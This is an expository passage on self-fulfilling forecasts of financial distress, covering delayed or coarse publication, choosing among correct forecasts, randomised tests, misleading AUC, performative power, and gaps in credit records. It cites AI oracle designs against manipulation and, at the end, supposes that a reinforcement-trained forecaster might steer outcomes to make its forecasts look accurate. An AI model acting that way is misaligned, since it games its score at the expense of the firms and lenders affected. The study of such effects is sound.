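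Delaying publication removes the incentive to steer only if the period being scored has ended by the time the forecast comes out. An agency could seal a forecast of defaults over the next three months and publish it after those months have passed. The predictor would then gain nothing from creditors' reactions, but anyone who might have rescued the borrowers would get the warning too late.

Short-term forecasts can work without a delay when people react slowly. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland that used only short-term forecasts, so that new public health measures would have little effect on the result. This wouldn't work for a bank run, because depositors can react within hours.

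Publishing a range or a grade instead of an exact number also limits what the forecaster can do. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes or no. This is a sensible precaution against an AI that might manipulate people with cleverly written text, but it does much less to prevent a self-fulfilling warning, because a single word can start a run. Credit rating agencies already choose from a short list, and in the four-grade example based on Manso's model, any of the four grades would be correct if the agency published it.

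Ranges can even make lenders react more suddenly. If an agency says only whether a firm's risk is above or below 30%, a change from 29% to 31% puts the firm in a different category, and every reader sees it at once. With exact numbers, lenders with different thresholds would react at different points.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest checking whether giving an answer changes which answer is best. Suppose a regulator asks which of two firms is more likely to default, and their risks are 40% and 15% if nobody answers. If naming the second firm raises its risk to 35%, the first is still the right answer. If naming it raises its risk to 60%, the predictor can make either answer correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend not asking the question in that case.

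### When several forecasts are correct

Some of these methods stop rewarding predictors for ruinous outcomes but can still allow them. In the loan example, a score based only on error treats 10% and 95% as equally good. Hudson finds the same indifference when predictors compete over single overall forecasts, with one publishing first and its rivals then submitting theirs secretly. If the published forecast is wrong once people have reacted to it, a rival can win by submitting the right one, so the first predictor has to publish a correct forecast. But it has no preference between correct forecasts, and *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* warns that the result "could still be disastrous".

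The simplest rule is to publish whichever correct forecast does the least harm, here 10%. Manso's advice to rating agencies is similar. Publishing 10% doesn't deceive the lenders, because the risk is 10% once they have read the forecast. But the forecaster has to know how they will react. If they would refuse to renew the loan at anything above 8%, publishing 10% would ruin the firm. The forecaster also has to decide whose harm counts, because renewing a loan may save jobs this year but cost the lenders more if the firm fails later.

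One objection is that a forecaster who weighs consequences is no longer a neutral source. Lenders who read "10%" may wonder whether the forecaster understated the risk to protect the firm. For example, in Holden and colleagues' model, an agency's known bias towards borrowers backfires.

This is a strong objection to publishing false reassurance, but a weaker one to choosing between correct forecasts, because accuracy alone can't settle which of them to publish. If the forecaster ignores the consequences, the choice may depend on where retraining happened to start, which is no more neutral than considering them and may ruin the firm. The two practices can also be told apart by their track records. If a forecaster publishes 10% for many firms whose true risk is 20%, about twice as many will default as it predicted, whereas the predictions of one that only chooses between correct forecasts will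 match the default rate.

The forecaster could instead publish every correct forecast and explain what each depends on. This is more open and shows lenders that the firm's survival depends on what they do together, but it doesn't help them agree. Suppose that after reading both numbers, the lenders of 40 in every 100 firms refuse to renew (an invented figure). About 44 of the 100 firms would default, compared with 10 if the forecaster had published only the lower number. Publishing every forecast is therefore not neutral either, because seeing the 95% may frighten some lenders away.

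A third option is to give the list privately to a decision-maker, such as a bank supervisor or a committee of the firm's main lenders. This leaves the judgment about harm to someone accountable, who may be able to secure the better outcome by arranging the renewal before anything becomes public. The choice of decision-maker matters because a firm's managers would nearly always choose the reassuring forecast, and a government that can't afford a rescue might do the same.

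Conditional forecasts seem best when they can be given directly to a single bank or a small group of lenders, who can act together and don't need the forecaster to choose for them. A company with thousands of bondholders has no such group, so its forecaster will have to choose. The forecaster could reduce the suspicion of bias by announcing in advance that it will publish the least harmful forecast only when more than one is correct.

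## How can a distress predictor be tested when its forecasts change the record?

The surest test is to publish forecasts for a randomly chosen group of firms, withhold them for the rest, and compare the two groups' failure rates. Checking whether the published forecasts come true is not enough, because forecasts can be perfectly calibrated even when they cause the failures they predict.

Suppose a model gives each of 200 firms a 30% risk of failing within a year. Its developer publishes the scores of 100 firms chosen at random and keeps the others secret. Over the year, 30 of the firms with published scores fail, compared with 15 of the rest.

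The model would look perfectly calibrated to someone who saw only the published scores, but it would seem to overestimate the risk to someone who saw only the secret ones, because half as many of those firms failed as it had forecast. Comparing the groups suggests that publication doubled the failures, though some of the gap could be luck because each group has only 100 firms. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the failure rate runs from about 4 to 26 percentage points.

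A model can easily end up like this if its developer always publishes its scores and retrains it on the results, as in the earlier loan example.

### Models that stay accurate while patients do worse

Hospitals have the same problem when they use predictions to decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

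Researchers usually judge such models by discrimination, or how well they rank people by risk. A common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A bank could make the same mistake as the medical centre. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has always renewed its loans to 200 firms, and that 30 of the 100 weaker firms and 10 of the 100 stronger ones fail each year. It then adopts a model that puts the two groups' risks of failure at 30% and 10%, and stops lending to the weaker firms. After that, 60 of the weaker firms fail. The model's AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.77, although using it has caused 30 more failures.

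The AUC can also rise when a model helps firms. If the bank had previously lent to neither group and began lending to the stronger firms because of the model, fewer of them would fail and the AUC would rise too. If rescuers instead used the model to find and help the weaker firms, the AUC would fall, and a regulator who relied on it might withdraw a model that was helping to save firms. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects.

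Calibration is more informative if we check it both before and after release. In the bank's case, this would reveal the change, because the model forecast a 30% risk for the weaker firms and 60% of them failed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start using it, its use has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either their treatment stayed the same, or it changed only where the treatment has no effect. But if the bank retrains the model on the new failures, the score for the weaker firms becomes 60% and the model is calibrated again. The check then reveals the change only if someone kept the old forecasts.

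The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody. In more varied cases, harm and benefit can cancel out, and a change in the economy can also hide an effect.

The warning about accuracy also applies to lending, but harm has to be defined more carefully. Doctors are supposed to choose the best treatment for the patient, while a bank may be right to refuse a loan it expects to lose money on. A fair test therefore has to count lenders' losses as well as firms' failures. A firm's creditors also react to each other, which makes it harder to tell which decision the forecast changed.

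Acting on a forecast can also stop people from finding out that it has become wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model used to rule out ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If the machine later improves enough to help these patients, nobody will notice, because none of them receives it. Similarly, a bank that never lends to firms below a certain score won't notice if such firms become able to repay its loans.

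*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can obstruct learning even if it doesn't change the outcome. When lenders abandon a firm that would have failed anyway, the records look the same as if they had caused the failure.

### Holding forecasts back

A developer can first run the model silently for a year, storing its forecasts without showing them to anyone. The results show how accurate the model is when its forecasts can't influence the outcomes. In the 200-firm example, a silent year would have shown that a 30% score was twice as high as it should have been. Scoring firms from past years is quicker but less reliable, because the model's training data may include what happened to them.

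Failures during the silent year also provide a baseline for failures after release. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that before-and-after comparisons are prone to bias, because other policies and general trends can change at the same time. If a recession began in the month of release, failures would rise even if the forecasts had no effect.

Random withholding avoids this problem because a recession would affect both groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors can see the model's predictions and then compare their patients' outcomes. Choosing lenders at random would work less well for a firm that borrows from several banks, because the banks without access would notice when the others pulled out. Randomising by firm would be better, so that either all of a firm's lenders see its forecast or none do.

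If keeping a forecast secret for a year is unacceptable, the developer could delay it for a random group of firms. A three-month delay would show the effect of publication over those three months. But so short a period can make a warning look more destructive than it was, as with Senator Schumer's letter about IndyMac. After the delay, both groups have had the warning, so comparing them no longer shows what would have happened without it.

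### What a log of forecasts can show

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that if a model always gives the same score to firms with the same recorded facts, a developer who records every score still cannot determine the scores' effect from the data without experiments or further assumptions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's published score is 10 percentage points for each unit of debt a firm has, and that the actual risk of failure is 15 points per unit. Debt alone might cause all 15 points, or it might cause only five, with each point of the score adding another point of risk. Both explanations fit the records perfectly because debt and the score always rise together, but they imply different risks under a new model. A firm with two units of debt has a score of 20% and a risk of 30%. If a new model gave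 it a score of 10%, its risk would stay at 30% under the first explanation but fall to 20% under the second.

Auditors' opinions were hard to test because auditors had private information about the firms. An AI developer can rule that out by logging everything the model read, but then firms with identical inputs all have the same score, so there are no differently scored firms to compare them with. If staff decide which scores to publish, their own private information becomes a problem.

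Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which researchers can recover the effect. In one, the score varies at random, for example because the publisher adds noise to protect privacy. A language model that gives slightly different forecasts from the same documents would provide some of this variation without added noise, as long as the developer publishes one run and not an average of many. But if the random variation never moves a score by more than five points, researchers can't learn from the data what a 60% forecast would do to a firm that normally gets 30%.

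A forecast's effect can also be measured when the publisher sorts firms into grades. If every firm with a score above 30% gets a public "high risk" label, firms at 29.9% and 30.1% are almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in failures at the cut-off would be the effect of the label. The estimate applies only to firms near the cut-off unless the label affects all firms equally. It may not, since the historical bank runs suggest that warnings harm weak institutions much more than strong ones. The comparison also fails if managers can adjust their accounts to stay just on the safe side of the cut-off, as some firms seem to do with S&P's thresholds.

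The effect can also show up when the score follows a more complicated pattern than the firm's underlying risk. If risk rises in a straight line with debt but the score follows a curve, any matching curve in the failure rate must come from the score. This assumption about risk is hard to rely on for firms in distress, because their underlying risk may jump when they can't pay the next bill.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried this method on American census income data, with simulated reactions to the predictions. They trained a second model to predict the outcome from a person's characteristics and the original prediction. When the original prediction followed a simple fixed formula, including it made the second model worse at predicting outcomes after the formula changed. When the predictions were noisy, rounded or based on a more complicated formula, including them made the second model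 about as accurate as one trained on data from after the change.

Even a little noise was enough, but the main tests used 200,000 records and a reaction that grew steadily with the prediction. A rating trigger would be harder to detect, because it does nothing until the score reaches a certain level. The researchers advise changing a deployed model gradually, because estimates become less reliable as scores move further from those people have already received.

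### Rule changes, assumptions and simulated readers

Governments sometimes create useful tests by changing who can see a warning. The best example involving firms is Argentina's decision to share more credit grades, which let Hertzberg and colleagues separate the effect of banks' fear of each other's reactions from the effect of any new information about the borrower.

Other changes have removed warnings. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about 21% of adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) combined the deleted entries with records of all the country's bank borrowers to identify whose warnings had disappeared. In 2017, American credit reports dropped public records other than bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that people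 who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Their card limits rose by 6%, but so did their card debt. Removing a warning can therefore make borrowing easier without necessarily making the borrower safer.

When nothing varies at random, researchers can fall back on a sensitivity analysis, as Papakostas and colleagues did when they varied their assumption about how much auditors privately knew. This can show that a conclusion depends on an assumption, but not whether the assumption is true.

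*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests separating decisions that doctors made without access to an AI prediction, or in spite of one, and giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Lenders could do the same. But a bank that lends to a firm in spite of a bad score may know something good about the firm, so such borrowers are not a fair sample of firms with that score.

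Researchers can show simulated readers the same firm with a forecast of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and trace the whole response function. Tests on real firms can't do this, because each firm has only one history. However, AI depositors have so far matched people's behaviour only loosely, and laboratory volunteers risk much less than real lenders. Simulation is therefore less useful for measuring real responses than for finding forecasts that might set off a sudden reaction. A developer can then take extra care before publishing those forecasts.

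### How much can a forecaster move events?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a digital platform can change what its users do. It also works for a forecaster. Performative power is the largest average change in outcomes that a forecaster could cause through any of the actions open to it:

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

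Here u is a firm and f is an action the forecaster could take, such as publishing a different set of forecasts. The firm's current outcome is z(u), and its outcome if the forecaster took that action is z_f(u). The distance between them is "dist". If the outcome is the firm's risk of failure, the distance is the size of the change in percentage points, up or down.

Measuring the effect of any one action gives a minimum for the forecaster's power. For the 200 firms, publishing a 30% score raised the average risk by an estimated 15 points, so the forecaster's power is at least 15 points if that estimate is right. It could be higher, because a published score of 60% might raise the risk more, or because publication might save some firms. Suppose publication raises the risk by 10 points at half of all firms and lowers it by 10 points at the other half. The average effect would be zero, but the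 forecaster's power would be 10 points. A trial that finds no average effect therefore does not show that the forecaster is harmless.

The measure also helps show how much accuracy a forecaster could gain by influencing outcomes. Hardt and colleagues proved that this gain is small if the forecaster has little power over outcomes and the loss function changes smoothly with the data. They considered all the models the forecaster might deploy, so testing one model can't establish that the forecaster's power is low.

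In one theoretical model of platforms, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none because users can easily switch. This result may not apply to credit ratings, because a company whose loan contract uses the lowest available rating can't escape a harsh rating by ignoring the agency that issued it.

Influence also depends on the size of the audience. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in a 2025 review of the field, describe an online experiment in which consistently moving the first search result down the page could change its traffic by as much as 66%. In a thought experiment, they combine this with assumptions about how many of a shopping site's visitors come from Google and how often the site appears near the top. They conclude that Google could influence about 30% of the site's visits. Similarly, if a warning adds 15 points to a firm's risk but the forecaster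 covers only a fifth of the firms in a market, its power over the whole market is at least three points. (The last two figures are invented.)

### What the records must contain

A usable dataset must record the forecast, who saw it and when, what they did, what happened to the firm, and what happened to comparable firms without a forecast. For an AI predictor, it should also record the model's version and inputs. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that standard machine-learning datasets rarely include the predictions that people saw when the data were collected.

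Who read a forecast matters, because a published forecast may go unread. In the example of the 200 firms, if lenders read only half of the published scores and unread scores had no effect, the average increase of 15 points would mean an average increase of 30 points for the firms whose scores lenders read. Timing also matters, because creditors may act on a rumour of a warning before it is published, as SVB's downgrade showed.

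Testers also need to know what lenders did. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest forecasting default separately for each interest rate, so that a model doesn't underestimate the risk when its high score leads the bank to charge more. This requires a record of the rate each borrower paid. Even so, Boeken and colleagues point out that a forecast can lead people to take a harmful action and still be correct for that action.

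This part of the record is missing for a predictor of school dropout in Wisconsin. From 2012 to 2023, the state gave schools a score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 facts, to identify those likely to drop out. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state didn't tell schools how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did.

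In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. They used the method of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues to test whether the scores themselves had affected graduation. An effective warning would be self-defeating, since pupils with a high risk score would get help and stay in school. The researchers questioned how much individual predictions add where inequality largely determines the outcomes. Without records of the help pupils received, no analysis of the scores can show which kinds of help worked.

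The main records of financial distress have gaps too.

| Records | Forecast | Who saw it, and when | What they did | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American going-concern opinions, 2000–2014 | An opinion or none, with no probability | Public once filed, but readers unknown | Not recorded | Bankruptcy within a year | Firms that look similar on paper |
| American bank runs, 1863–1934 | Some rumours and news reports | Readers unknown | Whether depositors ran | Whether the bank failed | Banks without a run |
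| S&P's published thresholds | Ratios that could lead to a downgrade | Public, but readers unknown | Changes in firms' debts and payouts | Downgrades, not defaults | Average thresholds for similar firms |
| Argentine credit register, 1998 | Each bank's grade for the firm | Known from the sharing rules | How much each bank lent | Default | Firms whose grades were already shared |

The Argentine register comes closest to a usable dataset, because its rules determined which banks could see which grades. But the grades were not probabilities, and a bank could change a grade once it knew others would see it. The datasets that developers use to train AI forecasters on past events do contain probabilities and clear outcomes, but nobody acted on the forecasts.

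### Where the comparison with financial distress breaks down

Failures are so rare that a trial might need tens of thousands of firms. The earlier estimates of how much a going-concern opinion raises the average firm's risk of bankruptcy ranged from 0.3 to 10 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point increase at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 95 firms in each group. Detecting a 0.3-point increase would take about 42,000 in each, roughly twice the number of observations behind those estimates. Testers could learn more from fewer firms by also measuring how often creditors cut lending or demand faster payment. These reactions come sooner than bankruptcy and are probably more common, but they don't show how many firms will fail.

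Warnings can also affect firms that didn't receive them. In the example of the 200 firms, suppose 20 in each group would have failed if the developer had published nothing. Publication raises the number to 30 in the group with published warnings, and lenders move their money to the other group, where only 15 fail. The gap is 15 points, but publication raised the first group's risk by only 10 points and caused five more failures overall. Or suppose only 10 in each group would have failed without publication, and the warnings made lenders nervous about every firm, so that 30 and 15 failed. The gap is still 15 points, but publication caused 25 more failures.

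Consumer credit provides some evidence of such spillovers. After the American change in 2017, credit also shifted among people who had never had a public record, from those in parts of the market where such records were common to those in parts where they were rare. To measure spillovers, researchers could publish no forecasts in some towns or industries and many in others, then compare them.

Even a well-designed trial may be illegal or unfair. Listed American companies have to disclose a going-concern opinion, so researchers can't hide it from a random half of investors. Withholding a private forecast is easier legally, but a supplier who keeps shipping goods to a failing firm might reasonably object that the researchers withheld a warning. Publishing the forecast, however, could ruin the firm. Deciding at random whether to publish is easiest to defend when nobody knows which harm is greater,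 and the researchers should stop the trial once that becomes clear.

Firms choose their own auditors, which introduces bias. An AI developer could remove this bias by scoring every firm in a market with the same model, but it would return if firms could pay for a score or choose among competing models.

Human forecasters also have different incentives from a trained model. Auditors and rating agencies worry about fees, lawsuits and their reputations, whereas a model may be adjusted over thousands of forecasts to improve a single score. Even if auditors never steered outcomes to look accurate, a model that reinforcement learning had rewarded for doing so might still. We can therefore learn more from financial records about how creditors react to warnings than about which warnings a trained model would learn to give.
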